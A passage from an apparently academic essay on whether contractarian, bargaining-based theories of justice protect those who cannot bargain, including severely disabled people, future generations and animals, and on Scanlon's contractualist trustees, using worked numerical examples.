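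4. Providers give half to innocent partners and nothing to guilty ones. Active recipients accept offers from innocent providers and refuse all offers from guilty ones, however generous.

Most members are sometimes inactive, as people are when they are ill. Cara is always inactive, so she never provides and can never become guilty. Suppose Ada is her provider. Ada gains 5 units by keeping all 10, and Cara cannot retaliate. But from then on no provider will share with Ada, and active recipients will destroy whatever she produces. She will earn something only in rounds when she provides for an inactive partner and keeps everything.

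If those are a tenth of her rounds, she will average 1 unit a round instead of the 5 she would have got by sharing. She gains 5 now and loses 4 in every later round. If w is again the weight of the next round compared with this one, the later losses are worth 4w/(1 − w), which is at least 5 when w is 5/9 or more. Ada then does best to share with Cara, because the other members will retaliate even though Cara can't.

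Vanderschraaf also compared this rule with one that requires sharing only with active partners. Sharing with everyone looks least attractive to a provider who only ever meets inactive partners. He found that even she benefits from it if she is inactive herself more than 29.29% of the time. The same figure follows if each extra unit is worth less to her than the one before, with the whole good worth 1 and half of it about 0.707. The rule then gives her 0.707 in each round when she is inactive and takes 0.293 from her in each round when she is a provider. If she is inactive in a share x of her rounds, she gains overall when 0.707x > 0.293(1 − x), or x > 0.293.

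### Possible but not assured

Eriksson replies that this comparison leaves out the rule that self-interested people would like best. They could share with everyone who is temporarily inactive and exclude those who are permanently inactive. They would still get help when they were ill, and they would have fewer people to share with.

A simpler game shows the difference. Sugden (2019), in *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection*, adapts his own model of the collections that some British workers held for sick workmates before the welfare state. Suppose a group has 20 members, 2 of whom can never contribute. In each round, one member chosen at random falls sick. A contribution costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the sick person. The table gives average gains per round, compared with having no collections.

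| Rule | Each able member | Each member who can't contribute |
|---|---|---|
| No collections | 0 | 0 |
| Collections for everyone | 1.60 | 2.70 |
| Collections for able members only | 1.70 | 0 |

Both kinds of collection can last. Under the inclusive rule, a member who refuses to help loses her good standing and her right to receive help until she contributes again. Refusing saves her 1, but she has a 1 in 20 chance of falling sick in the next round and missing help worth 51, an expected loss of about 2.55. Under the exclusive rule, nobody loses good standing by ignoring the two who can't contribute, so an able member who helped them would give up 1 and get nothing back. Each able member gains only 0.10 a round from excluding them, but that is enough for self-interested people to prefer the exclusive rule.

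Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, distinguishes three complaints that critics often run together:

- **A system of mutual advantage can't protect the vulnerable.** Vanderschraaf's game answers this, since a single example is enough to show that it can.
- **It doesn't guarantee their protection.** Van Schoelandt concedes this, so he thinks contractarians must argue that a guarantee is too much to ask of a theory of justice.
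- **It probably won't protect them.** This depends on the circumstances, and he regards it as a subject for further research.

Whether self-interested agents help everyone depends partly on how hard it is to tell who will recover. In the example, if checking this lowers each able member's payoff by more than 0.10 a round, they do better by helping everyone. Eriksson suggests that this may be why people evolved a general tendency to share with the vulnerable. But she notes that it is now usually easy to identify people with severe permanent disabilities, which weakens the selfish case for including them.

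The second complaint seems to me the most serious. Most people think that neglecting Cara would be wrong in any society, including one whose able members had settled on the exclusive rule. Vanderschraaf's game can't explain why, because the exclusive rule is just as stable and is even better for the people who follow it. As the folk theorem suggests, providers could use punishment equally well to enforce a pointless rule, such as one requiring them to throw half of every tenth good into a river.

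Vanderschraaf worried that his theory might include too much, because once contribution is no longer required, a society's rules might also extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some animals. He claimed only that self-interested people could choose to share equally with everyone, not that they would. Eriksson argues that dropping the contribution requirement to reach a more acceptable result brings a moral premise into the theory, something Vanderschraaf had criticised Gauthier for doing.

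Sugden accepts that the premise comes from elsewhere. He thinks that able workers would set up collections for their own benefit and then include people who cannot work out of humanity. Adding "if they can" to "everyone who is not sick should contribute" is a small step. Once the inclusive rule exists, self-interest helps to maintain it, and people come to see following it as a duty. He sees no need to ask whether that duty is one of justice.

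I find this a plausible account of how protection could begin and last, but it requires humanity as well as bargaining. Self-interest would have maintained the exclusive rule equally well, so people must care about their vulnerable workmates when they choose between that rule and one that protects them.

### Derivative and contingent standing

Beaudry concludes that contract theories either fail to give people with severe intellectual disabilities a strong moral status, or give them one that is "merely derivative or contingent". Their status is derivative if it depends on someone else's concern, such as a parent's love, and contingent if it depends on facts that could change. For example, some people argue that those who need care benefit society by creating jobs for carers. Beaudry points out that if this were the reason to support them, society could replace them with any other source of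 work, such as making yoga mats.

Derivative protection may still be strong in practice. Parents may fight harder for a disabled child than any court would, and a well-funded insurance scheme could outlast them. But if Cara's parents die and the scheme closes, a contractarian can't say that anyone wrongs her by letting her starve. Beaudry suspects that philosophers who try to fit people like Cara into a contract already believe that such people belong to the community and are owed something, and don't get this belief from the contract. He would keep contractual thinking for relations between people who can bargain, and would base duties to Cara on care or guardianship. He admits that such a mixed theory would need a principled way to settle conflicts between the two kinds of duty.

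### People not yet born

People who will live centuries from now are even less able than Cara to affect a bargain with us. We can exhaust their soil or leave them dangerous waste, but nothing they do can help or hurt anyone alive today. Van Schoelandt quotes the philosopher Peter Vallentyne, who explains that Gauthier excluded future people because, like animals and young children, they offer able adults nothing that the adults couldn't get without their agreement. A trustee could object on their behalf, but self-interested bargainers would have no reason to listen.

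A contractarian can reply that generations overlap. Suppose the older people in a village can gain 10 units by cutting down the whole forest, or 5 by cutting half and letting it grow back. The young will support them in old age, which is worth 6, only if they leave half standing. The old then do better to leave half, since 5 + 6 is more than 10. The young do provide this support, because the next generation will support only those who supported their own elders. They also have reason to preserve the forest, because they will need something to hand over when they are old. The forest could therefore survive for centuries even if nobody cared about anyone beyond their own generation. But like other repeated dealings, the arrangement unravels if people know when it will end, because the last generation would have no successors to reward it for supporting its elders.

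The terms of a bargain between generations depend on who can do more damage. The old could threaten to burn the forest unless the young gave them far more support than was needed to compensate them for sparing it. The young can only threaten to withhold their support, which matters less to elders who have saved enough to live on. Earlier generations also determine what later ones have to fall back on if there is no agreement, so an early generation can weaken its successors' bargaining position before they are born.

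The argument fails most clearly for harms that appear late. Suppose we can save money by burying toxic waste in cheap containers that will leak in ten generations' time, causing 1,000 units of damage that nobody could then prevent. Our children will suffer none of it, so they have no reason of their own to punish us. In principle, each generation could demand compensation from the one before it for the losses it expected to face. But the demand would probably shrink at each step, because people discount distant losses or can't make their elders pay in full. If it halved at each of the ten steps, it would be about 1 unit by the time it reached us. We would then have a selfish reason to buy better containers only if they cost less than that.

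Many people care what happens to their grandchildren and would pay to protect them, which gives those grandchildren the same derivative protection that Cara gets from her parents. This concern is likely to be much weaker for descendants ten generations away, and people who have no children, or don't care about their descendants, don't have this reason to pay for the containers.

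## Animals and protection through the concern of others

Suppose a farmer gains 5 units a year from a hen if he keeps her in a cage (F, his gain from force) and 3 if he gives her room to move (C, his gain from treating her well). She can't agree to terms, and he doesn't need her agreement. He loses practically nothing to her resistance (K is close to 0). If he cares only about his own gains, he keeps her in the cage.

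Animals are the clearest case of powerlessness because most of the arguments for including weak people don't apply to them. Healthy people may pay for disability insurance because they could become disabled, but they don't risk becoming animals. Many disabled people can contribute once others remove the obstacles, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers animals a harder case partly for this reason. Physical strength doesn't help animals much either. According to Eggers, Hobbes accepted that a lion or a bear may be stronger than one man, but thought that people who join forces are stronger than any beast. Some philosophers would extend Rawls's veil of ignorance so that the parties don't know their own species, though Peter Carruthers rejects this idea. The extension doesn't carry over to a contractarian bargain, because the bargainers know that they are human.

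### Rights that animals might earn

Taylor (2014), in *Grounding Animal Rights in Mutual Advantage Contractarianism*, argues that contractarians have given up on animals too quickly. In his view, an animal has rights against people if it meets three conditions:

1. It can change its behaviour in response to how people treat it.
2. It can impose a cost on people who mistreat it, for instance by withholding something they want.
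3. This cost is greater than what they gain by mistreating it.

Mosquitoes fail the first condition. Taylor would gladly feed them if they stopped biting him, but they can't stop in return for food. A ladybird fails the third, because it may bite a child who picks it up, but the bite isn't painful enough to put him off. Bees may once have met all three conditions, because their stings kept people away from their hives, and then lost their rights when people found ways to avoid the stings. A cat can qualify if its owner wants its affection, because it can keep away from him.

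Taylor applies the conditions to four kinds of animal, though he expects individuals to vary.

| Animal | Rights | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | Food, health care, protection and freedom from abuse | It can withhold affection or work, and may attack people if mistreated |
| Cow | Food, health care and protection from predators, but not life | Without these it gives people less milk or meat |
| Bear | None | It can't refrain from harming people in return for restraint |
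| Squirrel | None | It gives people nothing that it could withhold |

His case for dogs is the most convincing. A starved or beaten dog may attack anybody, including children, so even people who dislike dogs have a reason to forbid such treatment. They could remove the danger by killing all dogs, but others would lose the dogs' company and work.

Even these rights depend on how people use the dog. Taylor accepts that a dog in a useful enough medical experiment has no right against abuse or starvation, since a laboratory can confine it and does not need its goodwill. An owner could therefore end his dog's rights by selling it to a laboratory. If beating a guard dog made it guard better than kindness did, its usefulness would count against a right not to be beaten.

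The cow's rights are weaker still. Taylor admits that the cow can't deliberately withhold milk, and that she gives less without food only because of how her body works. A tomato plant also produces less without water, but nobody thinks it has a right to be watered. The cow, unlike the plant, has interests, but they don't determine what she gets. Suppose better feed costs the farmer 1 unit and brings him 3 units of extra milk, while a larger field costs 4 and brings 2. He will buy only the feed, however much the cow would like a larger field. In a drought he may not even buy the feed, and Taylor agrees that the cow would then lose her right to food.

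### Whether an exchange is an agreement

Eggers thinks a horse and its owner may have something closer to a contract. The horse behaves better towards people who treat it well, which gives the owner a reason to treat it well. The arrangement lasts because both benefit, so Eggers suggests we can reconstruct it as a hypothetical agreement. In *Contractarianism and Interspecies Welfare Conflicts*, Cohen (2008) wants contractarianism to include animals but sees little convincing evidence that they can agree to mutual restraint.

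Eggers requires less of the horse than Cohen has in mind, because it only has to respond reliably, not understand a promise. But the owner must also have a reason to prefer the exchange to force. Affection gives him one, because he can't get it by whipping the horse, though he may well be able to make it pull a cart that way. An exchange of services therefore resembles a contract only to the extent that the stronger side can't get the same service as easily without the other's goodwill. Few farm animals meet this condition, since people can take meat, eggs and leather from an animal that hates them.

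When a horse does pass the test, only people who want something from it, such as its affection, have a reason to treat it well. Eggers therefore adds a second route to protection, in which people who care about animals secure protection for them in their agreements with other people. G. R. Grice suggested this for young children in 1967. Peter Stemmer objected that it can't do much for animals, because not everyone cares about them and a moral agreement protects only the interests that all the parties share. Eggers answers that people can trade without wanting the same thing. One neighbour can swap his pears for another's cherries, and someone who cares about animals can likewise make a moral trade with someone who doesn't.

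### Standing by agreement

Cohen's proposal uses this kind of trade to give animals moral standing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Bob agrees to cooperate with Jane only if she accepts that she owes duties directly to his dog, Rosko. If Jane then harms Rosko, she wrongs the dog as well as Bob. Cohen adapts a distinction from the philosopher Christopher Morris. Parties who can restrain themselves in return for others' restraint have *primary* moral standing, and beings like Rosko have *secondary* moral standing because those parties agree to grant it.

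Taylor has a similar idea, which he calls *protectorate status*, but on his account Jane would owe her duty only to Bob, and it would disappear if Bob died. On Cohen's account she would owe it to Rosko too, so she could still owe Rosko decent treatment after Bob's death, and Bob couldn't release her from the duty just by saying he no longer minded.

Suppose that Bob and Jane can produce 20 units together and nothing apart, and that they divide their gains equally, as Nash's solution would recommend. Jane loses 4 units by leaving Rosko alone, and Bob values Rosko's safety at 6 units. If their bargain includes a duty to leave Rosko alone, their combined gain is 20 + 6 − 4 = 22, or 11 each. Jane takes 15 of the 20 units and loses 4, while Bob takes 5 and gains the 6 from Rosko's safety. Bob would have had 10 of the 20 units without the duty, so he has in effect given Jane 5 units for Rosko's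 protection.

If Rosko's safety were worth only 3 to Bob, including the duty would reduce their combined gain to 19, so they would leave it out. Rosko's suffering affects the result only to the extent that Bob cares about it.

This proposal departs from Gauthier, who assumed that the parties take no interest in how others fare. Eggers argues that mutual advantage does not require this assumption, and that Gauthier adopted it so his argument would also work for people who doubt that altruism exists. But the assumption also protects people who care about others. The philosopher Susan Dimock warned that such people can be exploited if their concern enters the bargain, much as Alice could extort resources by threatening animals that someone else cared about.

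### Protection that lasts as long as someone cares

Julia Tanner argued in 2013 that, even if secondary standing is direct, it is "counterintuitive and fragile", according to her abstract on PhilArchive. The parties may protect only the animals they like, and only when this doesn't conflict with their other interests. Jane owes nothing to a stray dog that can suffer as much as Rosko, because nobody made the stray's safety a condition of dealing with her. If Bob loses interest in dogs, or Jane no longer needs him, a new agreement between them would not protect Rosko either.

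Cohen accepts that the terms can change with the parties and their circumstances. He treats standing as a matter of degree that depends on how many people owe an animal duties, which of its interests those duties cover, and how strict the duties are, so an animal that loses one protector may keep some of its standing. In *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism* (2016), he argues that many animals can have enough standing to require what people ordinarily call "decent treatment", though some beings would have more standing than others.

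He could add that agreements can outlast the feelings behind them. If Jane is a constrained maximiser, she may keep her word about Rosko after Bob's death, and others who rely on her word will notice whether she does. A rule that thousands of people have accepted, such as an animal welfare law, doesn't depend on any one of them. But when the parties decide whether to renew it, those who no longer care about animals will have no reason of their own to agree.

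Another possible answer is that contractarian standing is fragile for everyone, since Big has no reason to spare Little once Little has nothing to offer. Cohen also uses secondary standing to include infants, so a contractarian who rejected it as too fragile would need another way to protect them. But contractarians' need for secondary standing doesn't make Rosko any safer, and it suggests that Tanner's complaint applies to contractarianism in general, not just to its treatment of animals.

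Shane Courtland has tried to make protection depend less on affection for animals. Eggers describes Courtland's argument as similar to Silvers and Francis's point about trust, that others will shut out anyone who visibly lacks sociable dispositions towards the weak. But this gives people little reason to do more than avoid a reputation for cruelty, since people don't refuse to do business with a kind colleague for eating meat.

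Tanner's objection that this view is counterintuitive is harder to answer. Cohen suggests that people may owe nothing directly to Gila monsters, which are venomous lizards. Because their saliva contains compounds useful in treating diabetes, bargainers might still forbid anyone to destroy them for no reason. Torturing one would then wrong other people but not the lizard, whereas most of us would say it is wrong mainly because of what it does to the lizard.

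Cohen also acknowledges that an animal's advocates may have too little bargaining power to get it any protection. How much his proposal can protect animals in general therefore depends on how far people with a weak concern for them can join together.

### How weak concerns add up

Bob loves Rosko, but most people care much less about hens they will never see. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* explains how bargaining can give such weak concerns a large effect. A *moral public good* is something many people want for moral reasons, such as less poverty or an end to factory farming. The economist Milton Friedman described the basic problem in 1962. He wrote that relieving poverty would benefit him just as much if someone else paid for it, and that people might all be willing to contribute if they knew everyone else would.

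Suppose there are 1,000 parties with one unit of money each. A party values a unit at 1 if it spends the unit on itself, and at 0.01 if anyone spends it on protecting animals. Nobody will pay for protection alone, because that means giving up 1 to get 0.01. But if all 1,000 pay, each gives up 1 and gets 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. All the money then goes to the animals, even though nobody cares about them more than before.

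The parties gain from such a deal if the number of parties times the value each puts on a unit of protection is more than 1. With 1,000 parties who value a unit at only 0.002, each would still get 2 for a cost of 1. At 0.0005, each would get only 0.5, so they would do better to keep their money. If they didn't care about animals at all, no number of parties would be enough. Bargaining can increase the protection that results from a weak concern for animals, but some of the parties must already have that concern.

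Forethought infers that how strongly people care may matter less than which concerns they share. This could be bad for unpopular animals. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 parties are dog lovers who value each unit spent on dogs at 0.05. If they fund dogs together, each contributes 1 unit and gets 600 × 0.05 = 30 in value. Joining everyone else to protect animals in general would give each of them only 10, so they would rather leave the hens out.

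Even people who want the same thing have a reason to let others contribute. If 999 of 1,000 parties contribute, the last one gets 9.99 from their contributions and keeps its own unit, for a total of 10.99. It would get only 10 by contributing, so this is another prisoner's dilemma, with 1,000 players.

They could sign a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs. Anyone who refused would then keep 1 instead of getting 10, so all those who care would sign, but one party who didn't care could block the scheme. A contract that needed only 900 signatures would avoid this problem. But the 900 signers would each get 9 and keep nothing, while the other 100 would get 9 and also keep their unit, so everyone would want to be among the 100.

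Forethought was at first optimistic about using voluntary contracts to fund shared goods, but now finds free-riding surprisingly hard to prevent. With advanced technology, people might edit their own values so that they no longer wanted a shared good and had no reason to pay for it. Forethought currently favours spreading power widely, under governments that can tax everyone for shared goods that people vote for. Such taxes would make free-riders contribute, but also people who don't want the good.

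The spread of power matters because a single ruler with all 1,000 units would have nobody to bargain with. If he valued protection at 0.01 a unit and his own spending at 1, he would spend nothing on animals. This assumes that he values every unit he spends on himself equally. If his own wants were soon satisfied, he might spend more on animals than 1,000 people who failed to coordinate.

The calculations also assume that people give more when their giving does more good. Forethought notes that people today rarely give a much larger share of their income to charity when they learn that it does more good than they thought. Coordination would add nothing among people who always give 1% to animals, because they would give no more even if 999 others matched every unit.

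### Parties who profit from the animals

So far in the example, nobody loses anything by protecting animals except what they choose to contribute. Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 parties are farmers who don't care about hens and would each lose 30 units if hens had more room. The other 900 each contribute one unit to the scheme and get back 9, so they gain 8 each, or 7,200 in total. The farmers would lose 3,000 in total. The other 900 could fully compensate them by giving up about 3.3 units each, and would still be better off.

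Instead of settling for 30, the farmers could ask for almost 72 each before the others would do better to abandon the scheme. If keeping hens in cages were worth more than 72 to each farmer, no payment could satisfy both sides. If the scheme needs every farmer's consent, the last farmer to agree could demand up to 4,230 once the other 99 have accepted 30 each. He has much less power if each farm can join separately, because his refusal then leaves only his own hens in cages. Paying farmers to stop also gives other people a reason to start keeping hens in cages, so that someone will pay them too.

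In all these deals, the people who care about the hens pay the farmers who confine them, because the bargain starts from what the farmers can do without an agreement, which is to keep using cages. Gauthier's proviso would rule out that starting point if the hens were people who could cooperate, but it does not protect hens.

The 900 could instead refuse to deal with anyone who keeps hens in cages. If a farmer gains 50 units a year from trading with them and would lose 30 by giving up cages, he will give up the cages without being paid. This is Bob's condition on a larger scale, and it works only if the 900 can do without the farmers. As Eggers points out, people who don't care about animals can block protection if there are enough of them and the others depend on their cooperation. If the farmers grow most of the food, a boycott may hurt the 900 more than it hurts the farmers.

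A majority that can enforce its concern for animals can also enforce its prejudices. Taylor gives the example of a majority that threatens gay people because it disapproves of their relationships. He replies that everyone is in the minority on some issue, so everyone gains from a general limit on such threats. To keep to uncontroversial cases, he considers only protections that the vast majority strongly want. He thinks most people in North America are disgusted by cruelty that serves no purpose, but accept harming or killing animals when necessary for some benefit. By that standard, the hen would probably stay in her cage, because caging hens makes eggs cheaper.

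## Scanlon's trustees and other ways to represent those who cannot bargain

In a bargain, the hen's suffering counts only if someone who cares about it has something to trade. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) proposes that an act is wrong if it violates principles that no one could reasonably reject. Bargaining power plays no part in this test, and the people who apply it already want principles that others with the same aim could accept. A *trustee* might object on behalf of a being that can't speak for itself.

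### How reasonable rejection works

Suikkanen, in *Contractualism*, explains why Scanlon doesn't simply ask what people accept. Some people are so modest that they put up with bad treatment, and their consent doesn't make it right. Scanlon asks instead what they could reasonably reject, whether or not they do. The test works roughly like this:

1. Compare a rule that permits the act with a rule that forbids it.
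2. Work out what each person's life would be like if people generally followed each rule.
3. Find the strongest objection that any one person has to each rule. It must concern that person's own life, such as pain or a loss of control over their body. Nobody may object that the act would wrong them, because the test is supposed to settle that.
4. Reject the rule that faces the stronger objection.

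In *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, Parfit discusses Scanlon's best-known example. Jones has had an accident in a television station's transmitter room, and sparing him an hour of severe pain would mean interrupting a football match that very many people are watching. Scanlon argues that we should help Jones however many people are watching, because each viewer's complaint is much weaker than his and nobody suffers the sum of the viewers' disappointments.

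Now suppose the hen has a trustee. A ban on cages would cost the farmer 2 of the 5 units he gains from her each year. If he raised prices to recover this from 1,000 customers, each would pay 0.002 units more a year.

| Who objects | Complaint if cages are allowed | Complaint if cages are banned |
|---|---|---|
| The hen, through her trustee | Lasting pain and confinement | None |
| The farmer, if he bears the cost | None | 2 units a year |
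| Each customer, if they bear it | None | 0.002 units a year |

The hen's complaint is the strongest, so her trustee can reasonably reject a rule that allows the cages. It makes no difference that she can't resist or refuse to trade. The answer might change if the farmer's family would go hungry without the cages, because he would then have a serious complaint too.

In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) calls this kind of justification *interactive*, because each person must take the others' reasons into account. He contrasts it with the theories of Gauthier and Gerald Gaus. On Gaus's view, other people's reasons bear on what someone must accept only if he cares about those people or if their likely actions affect him. So a single person who thinks some needy people don't deserve help can block a duty to help them.

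Parfit objects that comparing single complaints can give absurd results. Suppose Jack and a million other people will die at 30. Doctors can give Jack 40 more years, or give Jack and the others 5 more years each. Jack has the most to lose, so the test favours giving him the 40 years. Scanlon now agrees that he was wrong to consider only the strongest complaint on each side. If a rescuer can save either one stranger or five, the one can't reasonably reject a principle of saving the five, because he must take the reasons of all five into account.

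This change could weaken the hen's protection. If reasons can add up, enough small savings for customers might outweigh her complaint. But Scanlon's argument about the strangers assumes that their reasons are equally strong, and he says he has no general explanation of how opposing reasons add up.

### Whom Scanlon thinks we can wrong

Scanlon allows for trustees but doesn't appoint one for the hen. According to Elmore's *A Critique of Scanlon on the Scope of Morality* (2021), Scanlon thinks we can wrong only beings to whom it makes sense to justify ourselves. The capacity to feel pain isn't enough, because such beings must have *judgment-sensitive attitudes*, such as beliefs and intentions, for which we can ask them to give reasons.

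Infants don't yet have these attitudes, but Scanlon regards them as the same kind of creature as the adults they will normally become. Cara, who was born with a severe intellectual disability, may never develop them. Scanlon thinks we clearly have reason to treat people like her as his theory requires, because they are born to humans. A trustee can ask what Cara could reasonably reject if she were able to reason.

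Elmore agrees with the philosopher Matthew Talbert that this looks like favouring one's own species. Cara's parents could reason, but that doesn't give her any ability that a dog lacks. Talbert also points out that Scanlon's test idealises everyone, since it depends on what ordinary adults would reject if they were more thoughtful. In effect, each adult is already their own trustee, so he finds it arbitrary to refuse trustees to animals.

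Scanlon's formula covers what people owe to one another, and he places most of our duties concerning animals outside it, along with moral faults such as neglecting one's talents. He writes that an animal's pain gives us a reason to relieve it, and that "failing to respond to this reason is a moral fault". The farmer could therefore act wrongly in a broad sense without wronging the hen. Scanlon concedes, however, that torturing an animal can seem to call for guilt towards the animal itself.

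One of Scanlon's reasons for leaving animals out is that a trustee would object only to their pain, which is already a reason against hurting them. But leaving them out affects what people can demand of one another. Elmore explains that, without trustees, someone who wants to help suffering animals can reject a principle that would stop her from helping, but she can't reject one just because it lets other people ignore the animals.

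Parfit would remove this limit by letting people reject a principle because it makes things go much worse, even if it isn't worse for them. Anyone could then object to the cages, and the hen wouldn't need a trustee.

Parfit's main reason for the change concerns people not yet born, whom Scanlon does include. Suppose an energy policy benefits us slightly but greatly lowers the quality of life a century from now. The policy would also affect who has children with whom, so the people alive then would never have existed under a better policy. If their lives are worth living, the policy has not made them worse off, and a trustee would have no complaint to make on their behalf.

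### Choosing without knowing one's species

Another way to include animals is to extend Rawls's veil of ignorance. The philosopher Mark Rowlands argued in 1998 that nobody deserves credit for being born rational, any more than for being born rich, so the parties should not know whether they are rational or rich. According to *Much Ado About Nothing?* (2012), he considers contractarianism, properly understood, the "greatest ally" of animal rights, but he means a theory like Rawls's, not a bargain like Gauthier's.

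Barry imagined the negotiations taking place on Noah's Ark, where nobody knows their own species. Anyone who might turn out to be a hen has a selfish reason to ban cages. Barry saw no objection in principle to including all beings that can feel, and asked why a monkey or a dog shouldn't have a representative if a day-old baby can. But he doubted that it helps to imagine being another species, because "I would suffer from bear-baiting if I were a bear" means only that bears suffer from it, which is already a reason to condemn it.

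Barry later replaced Rawls's veil with a version of Scanlon's test, and *Much Ado About Nothing?* argues that this left animals worse off. The parties now know that they are human, and each can veto a proposal. Someone with a large financial interest in hen cages could veto a ban on them, while people who object to the cages can cite only their own concern for the hens. The test may therefore rule out the ban unless the hens have a trustee, in which case it rules out the cages.

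### Carruthers's case for rational agents

Carruthers, in *The Animals Issue*, accepts that most animals can suffer but argues that none has moral standing. In his view, rational agents construct morality to govern their dealings with one another. A rational agent can follow general rules, such as "Don't tell lies", and consider what would happen if most people followed them. Any rational agent could veto a rule that denied it standing, so rational Martians would have it too.

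Carruthers gives infants and senile people moral standing to keep society stable. If the rules protected them only as their relatives' property, the state could kill a senile man for his organs and compensate the family. People would fight to prevent this, so sensible contractors would give every human standing. In *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of his 1992 book, he adds that there is no sharp line between a baby and an adult. If rights depended on how rational someone was, people could abuse the rule to exclude anyone they considered inferior.

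He thinks pets don't qualify, because people are less attached to them than to their relatives, and some cultures may not keep pets. Some activists have used violence to defend animals, but they act on moral beliefs, which his contractors must set aside. He also rejects a veil that hides species, because Rawls's veil hides facts that people widely agree are morally irrelevant, such as race, and people don't agree that species is irrelevant.

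The stability argument makes a senile man's standing depend on other people's willingness to fight for him, which is a kind of threat advantage exercised by his relatives. Carruthers considers the objection that some societies have abandoned weak infants or old people without collapsing. He replies that religion held those societies together and that most of them were struggling to survive. Even if he is right, the reply makes the standing of infants and old people depend on their society's beliefs and wealth.

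Carruthers's use of Scanlon's test is also open to question. He says that some people would veto moral standing for animals because of the burdens they themselves would bear. But on Scanlon's test, a burden is a good enough reason to reject a principle only if nobody on the other side has a stronger complaint. The hen has no complaint to set against the farmer's because Carruthers has already denied her a trustee.

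Carruthers agrees that torturing animals is wrong. He imagines Astrid, who leaves Earth forever in a rocket and, out of boredom, uses her cat as a dartboard. Nobody will ever know, so she can't upset any animal lovers. Carruthers says this is wrong because it shows that she is cruel, and that cruelty is a bad trait because cruel people are likely to hurt other people.

Astrid will never meet another person, so her cruelty can't have this effect. Carruthers can reply that we judge traits by their usual effects, but those effects depend on culture. He accepts that in a culture where people kept their attitudes to animals and humans separate, someone could slowly strangle a dog to improve the meat without being cruel. Most people would say both acts are wrong because of what they do to the animal.

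### What a trustee presupposes

Carruthers asks why anyone would appoint a trustee for animals without already believing that animals deserve protection. Morality would then be whatever people would agree to if they already believed that animals had standing, which he considers circular. He also asks why plants, mountains and old buildings shouldn't have trustees.

Scanlon had suggested an answer about mountains in 1982. *Much Ado About Nothing?* lists three conditions that he thought a being must meet to have a trustee:

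- Things can go better or worse for it.
- What is good for it is similar enough to what is good for us to allow comparison.
- We have some idea of what it is like to be that being.

Scanlon thought that a being able to feel pain would probably meet these three conditions, though he was unsure whether that was enough. Mountains meet none of them. But if the capacity to suffer determines who gets a trustee, that capacity might give a being moral standing without any contract. *Much Ado About Nothing?* makes this point about a similar condition of Cohen's.

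A contractualist can accept some of this criticism. Scanlon grants that his test has moral content, because it requires people to consider everyone's reasons and to treat similar reasons as equally important. He thinks the test would fail in its purpose only if it relied on the moral claims it was meant to explain, for instance by saying that people may keep their organs because they have a right to them. Once we decide that the hen counts, a trustee can still help settle how the farmer may treat her, but the trustee can't show that she counts.

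Having a trustee may also leave a being with a lower status. Nicholas Southwood, who bases contractualism on ideal deliberation, would give trustees to people who can't deliberate for themselves. Cook objects that this takes account of their interests without treating them as equals. Cohen is less troubled by representation, and thinks that if a being's interests aren't given their due, careless trustees are to blame.

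### Complaints from different kinds of mind

A trustee has to compare the hen's complaint with the farmer's. Suppose one trustee thinks a year in the cage is as bad for the hen as losing 10 units would be for the farmer, and another thinks it is as bad as losing 3. They still agree that the cage is worse than the farmer's loss of 2 units. But if their estimates for an insect ranged from 0 to 10, they could disagree about whether a farmer must spend 2 units to protect it.

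Barry, following Peter Singer, thinks we can often do without exact comparisons. Even if we prevented only the suffering that clearly matters more than the human interests at stake, we would have to change how we farm, hunt and experiment on animals. This seems right about the hen, but it doesn't help with insects or other minds very unlike our own.

Scanlon doesn't provide a common scale for comparing reasons. He thinks the strength of a reason depends on more than an amount of pain or a number of years, and that people have to judge whether it is sufficient against the opposing reasons. He allows that some of these questions may have no definite answer.

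Scanlon does have a way of limiting what people can demand of one another, but it doesn't carry over to animals. Parfit describes a case in which Grey could donate an organ to White, losing a few years of life and giving White many more. Scanlon doubts that White can reasonably reject a principle that lets Grey keep the organ. If people had to give up their organs to anyone who would benefit more, White might soon have to give this one to someone else, so he has a reason of his own to moderate his demand. The hen will never have to give up anything for the farmer, so her trustee has no such reason.

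Trustees might therefore demand a great deal. Carruthers expects that animals' representatives behind a veil would insist on equal rights, because they would have no reason to accept less.

### Why competitors would not appoint trustees

Scanlon's test assumes people who want to be able to justify themselves to others. Gibbard (2003), in *Reasons to Reject Allowing*, finds this ideal immensely appealing and thinks it explains why people care so deeply about what they owe one another. Scanlon doesn't try to derive the ideal from self-interest. Suikkanen explains that Scanlon considers fear of rejection by others the wrong kind of reason to act morally.

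Scanlon answers that we have good reason to want to live with others on terms that we can justify to them. Southwood objects that this isn't fundamental enough, and Scanlon replies that he doesn't see how to go deeper. He thinks morality ultimately rests on claims about reasons, and he admits that these may be "shifting sand" rather than bedrock.

Scanlon could therefore be right about which norms are justified even if competing agents never adopted them. This makes his theory much more useful to the powerless than Gauthier's, but it removes the connection between morality and competition. A self-interested farmer who gave the hen a trustee and followed the trustee's advice would lose 2 units a year and get nothing in return. If he competed with other farmers on price, he might also lose customers.

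He might still want to justify himself to the other farmers, because they could refuse to trade with him or retaliate if he cheated them. That gives him no reason to justify himself to the hen. People who care about her could refuse to buy his eggs unless he accepted a trustee for her, but her protection would then depend again on their concern and bargaining power.

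## Abolition, animal protection and the bargaining account of history

Self-interested competitors would not appoint a trustee to represent a hen's interests, yet human societies have sometimes given up a good deal to protect people and animals that could do little to help or harm them. If moral norms follow bargaining power, such cases should be rare, and most should involve some hidden benefit or threat.

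The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell think there are too many exceptions for the bargaining account of history to work. They argued this in a 2015 article in *Ethics* and at more length in their book *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They start from the common view that morality evolved because it helped the members of a group cooperate and compete with other groups. On that view, we would expect people to recognise duties only to those who can contribute to cooperation or disrupt it. But many people now believe that cruelty wrongs the animal itself, that moral rules apply regardless of race or sex, that all human beings have rights against their own governments, and that severely disabled people have a claim to support. Governments spend large sums enforcing laws based on these beliefs. Buchanan and Powell call this the *inclusivist anomaly*.

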